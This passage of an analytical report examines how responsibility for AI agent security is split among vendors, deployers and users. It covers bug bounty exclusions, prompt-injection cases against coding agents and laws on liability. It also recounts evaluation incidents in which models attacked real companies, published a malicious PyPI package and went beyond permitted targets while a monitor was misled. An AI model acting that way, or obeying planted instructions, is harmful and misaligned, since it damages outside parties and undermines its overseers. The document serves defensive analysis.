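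Other exclusions cover tests that a company doesn't want strangers to perform. Anthropic and Microsoft both exclude denial of service and attacks that require physical access. Anthropic forbids researchers from disrupting its services, so paying them for doing it would be inconsistent. Excluding physical intrusion doesn't mean that Anthropic leaves its offices unguarded.

Workload also affects what a bug bounty programme excludes. According to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026), Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source programme on 1 October because of a surge in automated submissions, most of them invalid. The exclusion did not make the software any safer. By contrast, OpenAI raised its top reward a month later to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws, according to Ticong's *OpenAI Expands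 AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (2026).

Deployers should worry most about exclusions that make the user responsible. Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking, and other programs on the computer may then run those files. Anthropic holds whoever turned the mode on responsible for the consequences. For a bounty event in early 2026, Microsoft excluded flaws in agents that users had designed insecurely. In both cases, the vendor has effectively told deployers that nobody else will fix the problem.

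### How long does approval last?

Vendors also reject reports when they expect another feature to prevent the attack. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a 2025 report that the vendor didn't consider a security issue because it expected the Workspace Trust feature to mitigate the attack. Workspace Trust asks users whether they trust a folder before the editor enables some of its functions, so the vendor's decision makes sense only if the user's answer is still right when the attack happens.

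Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* challenges that assumption for three other products. The security firm found that once a user approves a folder in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI or Google's Gemini CLI, the approval also covers every later change to its files, whoever makes it. Mindgard reported this to the three vendors in February 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI closed the report as informational, and Google closed it as intended behaviour.

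A shared code folder changes constantly, and a user who approved it in January hasn't seen what a new contributor added in March. The vendors can reasonably answer that the user did approve the folder, and that asking again after every change would train people to click "yes". But "intended behaviour" means only that the software works as its designers planned, which doesn't establish that users understood what they were approving.

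### Three default workflows

Nobody is present to approve a coding agent's actions when it runs in an automated workflow. Many projects now start an agent whenever someone reports a bug or proposes a change, and on a public project that person can be a stranger. Elad Meged of Novee Security tested such workflows at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using the vendors' own code repositories and default configurations.

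Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* quotes Meged as saying that "prompt injection was just the delivery mechanism." The vulnerabilities were in the harness. One stage approved a command because it looked safe, and a later stage published the command's output by default. Neither decision was wrong alone, but together they could expose a secret. The customer-list leak in Microsoft's example has the same structure.

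This matters for scope because a security team that sorted reports by how the attack arrived might have filed these under prompt injection and blamed the model. Every model will sometimes follow planted text, so the team could have stopped investigating there. But the vendors could fix the harness, and all three made changes.

Google's response was the most explicit. Its advisory of 24 April 2026, available as OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), has a severity of 10.0, the maximum on the standard scale. It covers two failures in Gemini CLI:

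- When the program ran without a person present, it automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings from it, even if a stranger had supplied the contents.
- In a mode that approves actions automatically, it ignored the detailed part of the operator's list of allowed commands. An operator who had allowed one harmless command had in effect allowed any command.

The updated program enforces the list and loads a folder's settings only after somebody has explicitly trusted the folder. Google made this change even though it breaks existing workflows that depended on automatic trust. Two months earlier, Google had told Mindgard that the way Gemini CLI handles trusted folders was intended. The two positions are compatible because a user had approved the folder at some point in Mindgard's case, while nobody had done so in the automated workflows.

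The update also gives operators more to do. Those who process only trusted contributors' work can set a variable that marks the folder as trusted. Those who process strangers' work have to harden the workflow following Google's guidance and then set the same variable. The variable doesn't show whether the workflow was hardened, so an operator who skips that step could restore much of the old exposure with one line.

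OpenAI's problem was a file of standing instructions that Codex reads when it starts work. An agent in one stage of a workflow could write to the file, and an agent in the next stage would trust the contents. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as untrusted input. Other companies with similar workflows may still be vulnerable unless they read the documentation and separate their own stages.

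At Anthropic, a planted bug report could lead to the theft of credentials for GitHub and for Anthropic's own service. Meged reported several versions of the problem. Anthropic patched each one, paid a bounty, and eventually assigned a CVE number. But Meged could see from each patch where the boundary had moved and where to look next. The last attack extracted secrets despite all the earlier fixes.

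Meged thinks Anthropic was right to pay and doesn't accuse it of careless work, but argues that a bounty for each bypass makes each one look like a separate problem that the vendor has now fixed. Under its May 2026 policy, Anthropic pays a single bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause, so the repeated payments suggest that it did see the bypasses as separate. Meged thinks they had a common cause: the harness classifies a command or source as safe early on, and later stages rely on that classification without checking whether it still holds. If so, a list of fixed vulnerabilities gives a deployer less reassurance than it appears to.

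### Duties under the EU AI Act

A vendor can't choose its legal duties the way it chooses its bounty rules. The European Union's AI Act assigns duties to three parties that matter for agents: the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of the AI system built on it, and the deployer. The system provider is usually the application developer from earlier sections. A bank that builds an agent for its own use is both system provider and deployer.

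Since August 2025, model providers have had to document their models and give developers enough information to build on them properly. Providers of the most capable models must also test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and protect the models from theft. These duties apply whatever the model ends up doing, so a provider can't avoid them by describing jailbreaks as the customer's problem.

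The duties of system providers and deployers depend much more on how the system is used. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but that most of its substantive obligations apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in the administration of justice or to decide who gets access to education. The coding agent in the ticket example probably isn't high-risk, but the recruiter's CV-scoring model from the earlier example would be, because it scores job applicants.

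The provider of such a system must make it resilient against outsiders who try to change its output, including through inputs designed to mislead the model. The provider must also tell deployers about foreseeable conditions that could weaken this protection. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign a competent person to oversee it.

An exclusion therefore has some legal weight if the provider puts it in the instructions. A deployer who ignores a clear warning not to expose the system to the public may breach its own duty. But the provider can't use the instructions to avoid its duty to make the system resilient. The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and most suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. That could be a significant change in a supply chain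 governed mainly by standard terms of use.

Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The earlier date is for stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this division suits agents. The Act assumes that each party has a clear role and that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. It relies heavily on providers to inform parties further along the chain. A model provider can document how often its model follows planted text, but it doesn't know that a customer has connected the model to a public bug-report form. The researchers argue that agents widen the existing information gaps between the parties, and that disclosure by providers doesn't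 solve fragmented responsibility.

Singapore's IMDA published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before deployment, make particular people accountable for it, apply technical controls and help users take responsibility for how they use it. The framework is voluntary, but IMDA reminds organisations that they remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

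### Who pays for the damage

A company can comply with the AI Act and still owe compensation, because the Act mostly sets duties and fines. Compensation depends on other laws, including the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

The revised directive treats software as a product. If a defect in it injures someone, damages their property or destroys their data, the manufacturer has to pay even if it wasn't negligent. Courts must consider cybersecurity when they decide whether a product is defective. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by a missing security update, as long as it controls the updates.

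Under the directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person, and its liability doesn't shrink because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage. If a court finds that a product was defective because it lacked a reasonable defence against planted instructions, the vendor can't avoid liability by blaming whoever planted them or citing its terms of use. The vendor could still argue that nobody can reasonably expect complete protection from prompt injection, and courts haven't yet settled how much people can expect.

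The directive's coverage of agents has large gaps, though. Only natural persons can claim, and not for data used for professional purposes, so the software company in the ticket example couldn't use it to recover the cost of the planted login change. If an intruder later used the weakened login page to delete a customer's family photos, that customer might have a claim. A customer whose private data was only leaked would have to claim under another law. The directive also doesn't apply to open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity, which protects many volunteers who publish agent tools.

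The best-known case against a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a passenger could apply for the reduction after the trip. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

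Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for the website's contents, and that customers didn't have to check one page against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

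The ruling is useful against any deployer that tries to blame its software, but it is narrow. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, so the tribunal didn't have to decide who pays when a stranger manipulates one. It also didn't consider whether Air Canada could recover the money from the chatbot's supplier. A threat model or contract that assigned the failure to the supplier might matter in a dispute between those two companies, but it wouldn't have changed the outcome of Moffatt's claim.

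### How liability changed banking

Banks faced a similar question decades ago. A bank could say that its customers' computers were out of scope. Legislators, regulators and courts repeatedly made that position expensive, and banks responded by securing devices they didn't own.

In the United States, Regulation E, a 1979 rule, made banks bear most losses from unauthorised electronic transfers if consumers reported them promptly. In 2005, regulators told banks to strengthen their online logins. Many banks responded with SiteKey, which showed customers a picture they had chosen earlier to help them recognise the bank's real website. Within a year, researchers had demonstrated an attack that relayed the picture through a fake site. Other studies found that customers logged in even when the picture was missing.

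Criminals then began to infect customers' computers with programs that made payments from inside a logged-in session, so the bank's server received a valid request from the right customer on the right computer. A code host is in much the same position when a manipulated coding agent uploads to it.

For business accounts, American courts asked whether the bank had used "commercially reasonable" security. In a 2012 case brought by Patco, a construction company, an appeals court decided that its bank hadn't. The bank's software had flagged the fraudulent payments as high-risk, but nobody acted on the warnings. Two years later, another appeals court ruled for the bank in a case brought by Choice Escrow, a property-settlement company. That bank had offered to require two people to approve each transfer, and the company had declined. The courts decided these cases by which party had failed to use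 a reasonable control available to it, rather than by where the bank's own systems ended.

Banks now identify customers' devices, protect their mobile apps against tampering, analyse how people type and tie credentials to particular hardware. For risky payments, some have stopped relying on the customer's computer. Germany's chipTAN system shows the recipient and the amount on a separate device, where the customer confirms them before the bank accepts the payment. A program that controls the customer's computer can change the payment there, but not what the device displays.

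A newer UK rule is the closest parallel to a manipulated agent. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into sending money, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. The customer authorised these payments, so a bank that checked only for authorisation would have found nothing wrong. The rule gives banks a financial reason to look for signs that someone has deceived the customer.

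Payment companies have begun to make similar commitments for agents. In April 2026, American Express announced that it would accept liability for certain purchases made by customers' agents. It can estimate what that promise will cost because each loss is a sum of money on a known account. The loss from a weakened login page is much harder to estimate because it might appear months later at a different company, and investigators would first have to discover that an agent had made the change.

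## How gaps open between layers

A responsibility gap is a threat that no party covers, although at least one party believes that another does. One example is the password upload in the earlier table of three components, which nobody inspected. Courts and vendors' security teams deal with such a gap after it has caused damage, but it usually opened much earlier, through decisions that made sense to the people who made them.

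### Four kinds of gap

Gaps come about in different ways, which affects who could notice them.

| Kind of gap | Example | Why people miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Unassigned threat | CoSAI's responsibility tables have no row for egress control | Nobody's list of duties mentions it |
| Mutual deferral | The IT department and the layer's makers each leave the password upload to the other | Each party's own documents look complete |
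| Disabled control | A developer installs Microsoft's toolkit without loading any rules | The product is there, and its dashboard may show the agent as governed |
| Expired assumption | The IT department relies on monitoring software on the laptop, and then an employee moves work into Claude Cowork's virtual machine | The documents were correct when somebody wrote them |

Comparing the parties' documents can reveal a threat that nobody is responsible for, or one that the parties left to each other. Finding a disabled control or an expired assumption requires inspecting the running system, because the documents describe a defence that somebody did build or a fact that used to be true.

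People often disable a control for a good reason, but this can leave a gap if the reason depends on a second control that nobody has checked. Anthropic found in July 2026 that this had happened in its own security tests.

### Anthropic's tests with Irregular

Before Anthropic releases a model, it measures how well the model can attack computer systems, partly to decide which safeguards the model needs. Some of these tests run in environments that Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, builds for its customers. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine on a test network to find hidden text called the flag.

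Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models kept their safety training in these tests but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that normally prevent misuse, because those safeguards would have hidden what the underlying model could do. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies involved and writes that neither knew about the connection.

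The fictional target in one scenario also had the same name as a real website. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers normally check that an invented company name doesn't belong to anyone, but they missed a little-known domain.

Each choice in the design of the tests depended on something that turned out to be false:

| Choice | What had to be true for it to be safe | What was true |
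|---|---|---|
| Run the models without misuse safeguards | The environment is sealed | It was open to the internet |
| Tell the model it has no internet access | The environment matches the prompt | The prompt was wrong |
| Set no limits on where the model may look for the flag | Everything within reach belongs to the exercise | Strangers' systems were within reach |
| Review only a sample of most transcripts, after the tests | A run can't do harm before the review | Some runs did |
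| Use an invented company name | No real company can be mistaken for the target | A real website had the same name |

None of these choices, including the unlucky name, would have endangered outsiders if the environment had been sealed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", which was the environment's configuration.

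### The harm, and how Anthropic found it

In four runs of one test, a model attacked a real company that shared its intended target's name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another test, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the package. One belonged to a security company whose scanner apparently treated PyPI packages as safe to install, and the model used the company's credentials to get further into its systems. In a third test, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

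No alarm in the tests alerted Anthropic to the three incidents. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own past tests for anything similar. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified the incidents by the next. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found that six were involved. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. PyPI had no part in the tests, but its automatic checks removed the malicious package and were one of the few defences that worked.

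Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the July review relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic came across this set in August, while collecting material for METR, a non-profit evaluator it had asked to investigate, and found a fourth incident in it, from January 2026. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The earliest known incident therefore came about six months before the discovery of the open connection.

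Anthropic says several checks could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely: testing every route to the internet before the evaluations began, watching the logs while they ran, or reading the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic says each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person who received an alert would often have had time to step in.

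Irregular points out that such tests are hard to monitor. The models are supposed to attack things, so the logs are full of attacks, and ordinary security tools flag nearly all of the activity. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular is right that permitted attacks are hard to tell from forbidden ones. But in a test that is meant to be offline, almost any connection to an outside address is a sign that something is wrong, and software can detect that without judging the model's intentions. Someone has to doubt that the test is offline before they would think to add this check.

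The wording of the prompt made things worse. It described the model as having no internet access, which was false once the network turned out to be open, and this gave the model a reason to treat every real system it found as part of the simulation. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if the network is open.

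### Why the kind of gap matters

The tests had more than one kind of gap. Anthropic had disabled the misuse safeguards on purpose. It seems that either nobody was assigned to confirm that the environment was sealed or each company left that to the other, though Anthropic doesn't describe what each company had understood before the misunderstanding was discovered.

The matching name is harder to classify, and Irregular's account of it drew criticism. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*) that the company had described the cause in three incompatible ways. Irregular blamed human oversight (a process failure, in Woodward's reading), noted that the real domain wasn't widely known (an unavoidable limitation), and included among its lessons that someone can register a matching domain after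 a test has been designed (an accident of timing).

Irregular plans to recheck its invented names before each run. As Woodward argues, this directly addresses only the case where someone registered the domain after the engineers chose the name. If the domain already existed, their assumption that the name was unused was wrong from the start, and they need a better first check. A repeated check might still catch what the first one missed, but Irregular's customers can't judge how much it will help without knowing which explanation is right.

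### The arithmetic of layered defences

Companies use several layers of defence because each layer can catch what the others miss. If layer i misses a fraction mᵢ of attacks, and the layers fail independently, the fraction that gets past three of them is

m₁ × m₂ × m₃

As an invented example, suppose each of three layers misses 10% of attacks. Together they let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. The table shows what happens to 10,000 attacks when the teams behind the layers start to rely on one another.

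| What the teams do | Miss rate of each layer | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|---|
| All three do their full share | 10%, 10%, 10% | 10 |
| All three relax somewhat | 30%, 30%, 30% | 270 |
| Two stop checking because they trust the third | 100%, 100%, 10% | 1,000 |
| All three leave it to the others | 100%, 100%, 100% | 10,000 |

Gaps can open even when no team is reckless. Suppose one team sees that the other two layers already stop 99% of attacks. Dropping its own layer would raise the share that gets through from 0.1% to 1%, which might seem acceptable in exchange for a faster product with fewer false alarms. The other two teams can reason the same way. If all three drop their layers, every attack gets through, even though each team expected an increase of less than one percentage point.

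The calculation also shows why each team needs to know whether the others are still doing their share. Anthropic's decision to run its models without misuse safeguards would have added little risk in a sealed environment, but the environment was open, and the company now believes the safeguards would have blocked the attacks.

### Why layers fail together

Multiplying the miss rates is only correct if the layers fail independently. In other words, learning that one layer has missed an attack must not make it any more likely that the next layer will miss it too. Without that assumption, the calculation is

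P(all miss) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₁ and M₂)

Here M₁ means that the first layer misses the attack, and the vertical bar means "given that". If the layers share a weakness, the second and third factors can be close to 1.

Another invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose all three layers rely on the same false assumption, and 2% of attacks happen to exploit it. Every layer misses those attacks. Suppose also that each layer misses about 8.2% of the remaining attacks, independently of the others. A team that tests its own layer will still measure a miss rate of 10%, because 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082 is about 0.10. But the three layers together now let through

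0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205

That is about 205 attacks in 10,000, roughly twenty times as many as the simple multiplication predicts. A fourth layer with the same assumption would hardly help, since the 2% would get past it too. An attacker who works out what those attacks have in common can send only attacks of that kind, and all of them will get through. Testing each layer separately would not show that the same attacks get past every layer.

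Layers that share a supplier can share a weakness. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular has confirmed that breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all belonged to the same issue. The four companies had their own models and security staff, but they did not have four independent chances to notice a fault because they were all using the same vendor's test environments. OpenAI (2026) described the same combination that Anthropic had found: a prompt that ruled out internet access, a misconfiguration that allowed it, and a fictional target whose name matched a real domain. OpenAI learned of the problem from Irregular on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had notified Irregular.

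Irregular concluded that the cases were "not materially separate incidents". Woodward objected that a shared root cause doesn't turn several incidents into one, and is right from the point of view of the organisations whose systems the models entered. But the shared cause is what matters to someone estimating how well a set of defences will work together.

Layers can also depend on the same information. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One type checks the model's written reasoning after a run for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It missed the PyPI case because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. In effect, the false statement in the prompt had passed through the model to the monitor. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before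 it happens, did reliably catch the behaviour.

The cybersecurity classifiers that Anthropic ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, because they block attacks whether or not the target is real.

### Two penetration tests

The Irregular case involved unusual tests with unusually dangerous models, but *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) found that more ordinary agent products can have similar gaps. In a penetration test, testers attack a system with its owner's permission to look for weaknesses. The IBM Research team tested two proprietary agent products in 2025, then asked the developers which protections they had been relying on. The team also reviewed OpenClaw's design and code as of February 2026 to see whether agent security had improved since the tests.

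The first product was an assistant that fixes reported bugs in code stored on GitHub. When a developer tags a bug report, the assistant reads it, looks for the fault and proposes a change. The testers had the product's code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a separate copy of the product to attack. They hid instructions in a bug report so that people reading it in a browser couldn't see them, but the assistant read them in the raw text. The instructions got the assistant to run commands of the testers' choice on the machine that hosted it. The testers could reach stored copies of other repositories from that machine.

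The developers had left much of the product's security to others. They told the testers that a user who tags a report is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent." But the user couldn't see the hidden text, so the approval didn't cover what the assistant did. Mindgard reported a similar problem with approved folders.

The developers also trusted their company's cloud systems, which had already hosted ordinary applications. That trust was out of date because an ordinary application does a fixed set of things, while an agent can write and run new code in response to a stranger's text. The existing monitoring didn't flag the testers' activity because it came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address.

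Inside the product, one check had weakened another. The developers had written a list of permitted commands and a list of forbidden ones, but the product treated any command that matched the first list as safe and didn't check it against the second. Some permitted commands could launch other programs, so the testers could use them to run almost anything. Checking these commands against the second list might have stopped some of the attacks.

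The second product was a platform on which customers build their own chatbot agents. Its developers imposed few restrictions because they regarded it as a playground and expected customers to add safeguards before putting an agent into real use. But customers' code ran on the platform's servers. The testers found that this code could connect to any outside address and that files from one session could remain for later ones, so one customer might read another's data. Customers could make their agents more careful, but they couldn't fix the platform's isolation, so the developers were relying on them for protection they couldn't fully provide.

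The model on that platform was a weak defence too. When the testers asked it for code that would give them control of the host, its output included a warning that the code might be unsafe, but it still wrote and ran the code. The testers could also run code through a debugging screen that bypassed the model, so even a model that always refused wouldn't have protected the servers.

OpenClaw had many more defences, including lists of permitted users and tools, and containers that can isolate what the agent runs. But Eykholt and colleagues found that its rules apply at several levels with complicated precedence, so a user can disable a protection without realising it. They also found that the agent's main session runs outside a container by default, with access to OpenClaw's own code and settings. In theory, a planted instruction could get the agent to switch off its protections one after another.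 Counting those protections as independent layers would greatly overstate how safe they make the user.

Eykholt and colleagues conclude that developers often delegate security to the model, through ambiguous prompts, or to users who can't fully assess the risks. Their evidence about users is direct, since both development teams had expected users to consent to the risks or add the safeguards. They give less evidence that developers rely on the model. Two products and one design review can't establish how common either habit is, and the products may have changed since 2025. The interviews are still valuable because they record what the developers expected other people to do about the flaws, while most vulnerability reports describe only the flaws.

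### Misconfiguration or division of responsibility

A sceptic could reply that most of these are ordinary mistakes. Irregular misconfigured a setting, and the first product's developer wrote a bad command filter. Such mistakes long predate AI agents, and engineers fix them by being more careful, without redrawing a table of responsibilities.

This view has good support. Anthropic wrote in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. Constantin reads the four companies' disclosures as being about managing a supplier. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports from a Bloomberg event that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the isolation controls hadn't been configured for the tests, that the company corrected this the same day, and that it had been under time pressure. Irregular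 typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. The sceptic seems to be mostly right about the command filter, since it would have been a bad filter whoever was responsible for it.

A forgotten setting explains how the connection in the tests came to be open, but not why it stayed open for so long. The setting would stay wrong until someone checked it, and both Anthropic and Irregular could have done so. Anthropic had spent the spring hardening its own systems, and it later wrote that this work had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Irregular's list of lessons begins with a clearer process for recording each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, which suggests that the forgotten setting was not the only problem.

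According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in a separate cybersecurity test that began on 25 July, and turned off their cybersecurity classifiers. Some of these models also went beyond the permitted targets. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute knew the connection was open, and it discovered the problem in three days, compared with about six months in the other incident. This is only one case, and the institute also failed to tell the models explicitly how they could use the internet. Still, the comparison suggests that an open connection is much more dangerous when everyone believes it is closed.

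Settling this requires knowing whether either company was responsible for confirming that the environment was sealed. If Irregular had clearly accepted that job and did it badly, "misconfiguration" is a fair description. If each company assumed the other had confirmed it, the division of work had failed before anyone configured the environment. Anthropic's word "misunderstanding" suggests the second possibility and Lahav's explanation suggests the first, and both may be partly true.

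Neither description covers the models' part in the incidents. In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real systems simply because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. It withdrew that conclusion in September and now describes the models' reasoning as biased towards that belief and their behaviour as reckless. When researchers edited the PyPI transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

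Anthropic then built a simulated test that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour on the real internet, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. But in the original tests, the model's own judgement was almost the only defence once the network was open, and even a 30% failure rate is far too high when there is so little else to prevent harm.

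## Ways to find and close the gaps

The test environments that Irregular built for Anthropic stayed connected to the internet for about six months because neither company knew about the connection. Checking for a connection is quick, but someone first has to realise that the safety of the tests depends on not having one. A team deploying an agent can therefore start by listing what it relies on to keep the agent safe.

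### An assumption register

A deployer can't check an exclusion such as "network attacks are out of scope", but it can rewrite the exclusion as a statement that is either true or false of its own system, then add who has to keep it true and what evidence would show that it is. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) requires evidence for every responsibility it assigns and lists five categories: governance (policies and approvals), technical (configurations and model cards), operational (logs and alerts), assessment (tests and audits) and attestation (statements by outside auditors).

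Here are five invented rows for the software company in the ticket example, with CoSAI's categories in brackets. A real register would name people as well as their roles.

| Exclusion | Assumption | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | The provider trains this version of the model to refuse requests for malware | Model provider, with the head of purchasing as contact | Model card, and results from testers who attacked this version (technical, assessment) |
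| Network attacks | Programs that the agent starts can reach only the model, the ticket system and the code host | Head of IT | Firewall settings, and a dated log of blocked test connections (technical, operational) |
| Physical access | Every laptop has an encrypted disk, and IT can cancel its tokens within an hour | Head of IT | Encryption report, and the result of the last cancellation drill (operational, assessment) |
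| Careless approval | A developer reads every change to the login code before it takes effect | Head of engineering | Result of a drill with a deliberately bad change (assessment) |
| Contents of uploads | Software on the laptop searches each upload for passwords | Nobody | None |

The last row is the password gap from the earlier table of three components, and the register shows that no one owns it. A register works well for threats that several parties have each left to the others.

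Genuine evidence may still not support the assumption. CoSAI suggests that suppliers of agent platforms provide, at minimum, documents on the agent's behaviour and override mechanism, plus a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor examines a company's controls over a period of time. A supplier could have an excellent report even if one customer's test environment were open to the internet. For each row, the owner should ask whether the evidence would differ if the assumption were false.

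A register built from exclusions also misses threats that no document mentions. The team can find some of these by listing the worst outcomes, such as a stolen customer database, and asking which row should prevent each one.

### Testing what the register assumes

The team then has to check the register against the running system. The most direct test is to try something that should be impossible. For example, if the agent's programs are supposed to reach only three services, a tester can run a program in the agent's environment, with the agent's permissions, and try to reach others.

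The tester should try to connect to an IP address, look up a domain name, bypass the proxy settings, and reach the internet through each internal service the agent can use. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an internal service, so a tester who only tried to open a public website could have missed that route. Running the same test on a machine known to be online also helps, because a failed connection could mean either that the network is sealed or that the test is broken.

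Anthropic made this kind of check routine after its incidents. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. Every organisation that tests such models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards must now commit to a set of practices. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model's own service, and the tester must verify this before every evaluation.

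Before an evaluation, the partner should check the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then ask the model to escape. People closely supervise this test, which runs without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and they tell the model to stop and report if it gets out. The partner should also confirm that the exercise can be solved, because agents often look for other ways to finish a task they can't complete.

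To catch problems during a run, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

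Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. This suggests that a team with limited time should check its configuration before it worries about unusual sandbox escapes.

Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August. In an earlier security effort that began in April, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Few deployers could do that, but trying to open a forbidden connection before each run takes almost no effort.

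These tests cover only the routes somebody thought of, and only the moment they ran. Alerts also depend on the people who receive them. In a separate review of training environments, Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives.

### Defaults that stop the agent

A team can reduce its dependence on such tests by choosing defaults that fail closed, so that a forgotten setting stops the agent instead of leaving it unrestricted. Microsoft's toolkit fails open when a developer loads no rules, unless strict mode is on. Podala Narasimha's October 2026 design for agents on Kubernetes fails closed in three places. The gateway between the agent and its tools denies any call that no rule allows. The agent's network blocks all connections in both directions by default. The cluster's control software rejects a request if an error prevents it from evaluating the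 policy.

The last of these settings doesn't help if nobody installed a policy. The control software then has nothing to evaluate and accepts any request the account has permission to make. To catch this, the harness could propose a harmless but forbidden action when it starts, and refuse to run unless the layer blocks it. The same test would also catch an installation of Microsoft's toolkit with no rules.

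Failing closed causes more outages. A mistake in a policy file can stop an agent, and so can an attacker who breaks the layer. For a coding agent this is mostly a nuisance, since a developer can do the work. It matters more for an agent that keeps a service running, so the team should decide in advance what that agent may still do when its checks fail. Letting it read logs but change nothing is often sensible.

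### Overlap for the worst outcomes

Some outcomes are bad enough to justify two or more checks that do the same job. Podala Narasimha builds this into the Kubernetes design, which has seven technical layers and a governance layer that spans them:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Gives each agent its own account and short-lived credentials |
| 2. Authorisation and admission | Limits the changes that the cluster's control software accepts |
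| 3. Execution isolation | Runs code that the agent writes in a temporary sandbox |
| 4. Network | Blocks traffic except to listed destinations |
| 5. Tool mediation | Checks each tool call and its arguments at a gateway |
| 6. Data and secrets | Keeps passwords out of the prompt and removes sensitive data from logs |
| 7. Detection and response | Watches for unexpected behaviour and can disable the agent |
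| Governance | Requires approval for risky actions and limits spending and repeated changes |

In one of the paper's examples, an attacker uses a log entry to instruct any agent that reads it to free capacity by shutting down the checkout service. An agent that can't make changes reads the log and passes a summary to a second agent, which plans the work. If the second agent proposes the shutdown anyway, the gateway and the control software should each block it.

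Podala Narasimha designed this system but left experiments on its effectiveness, delay and cost to future work.

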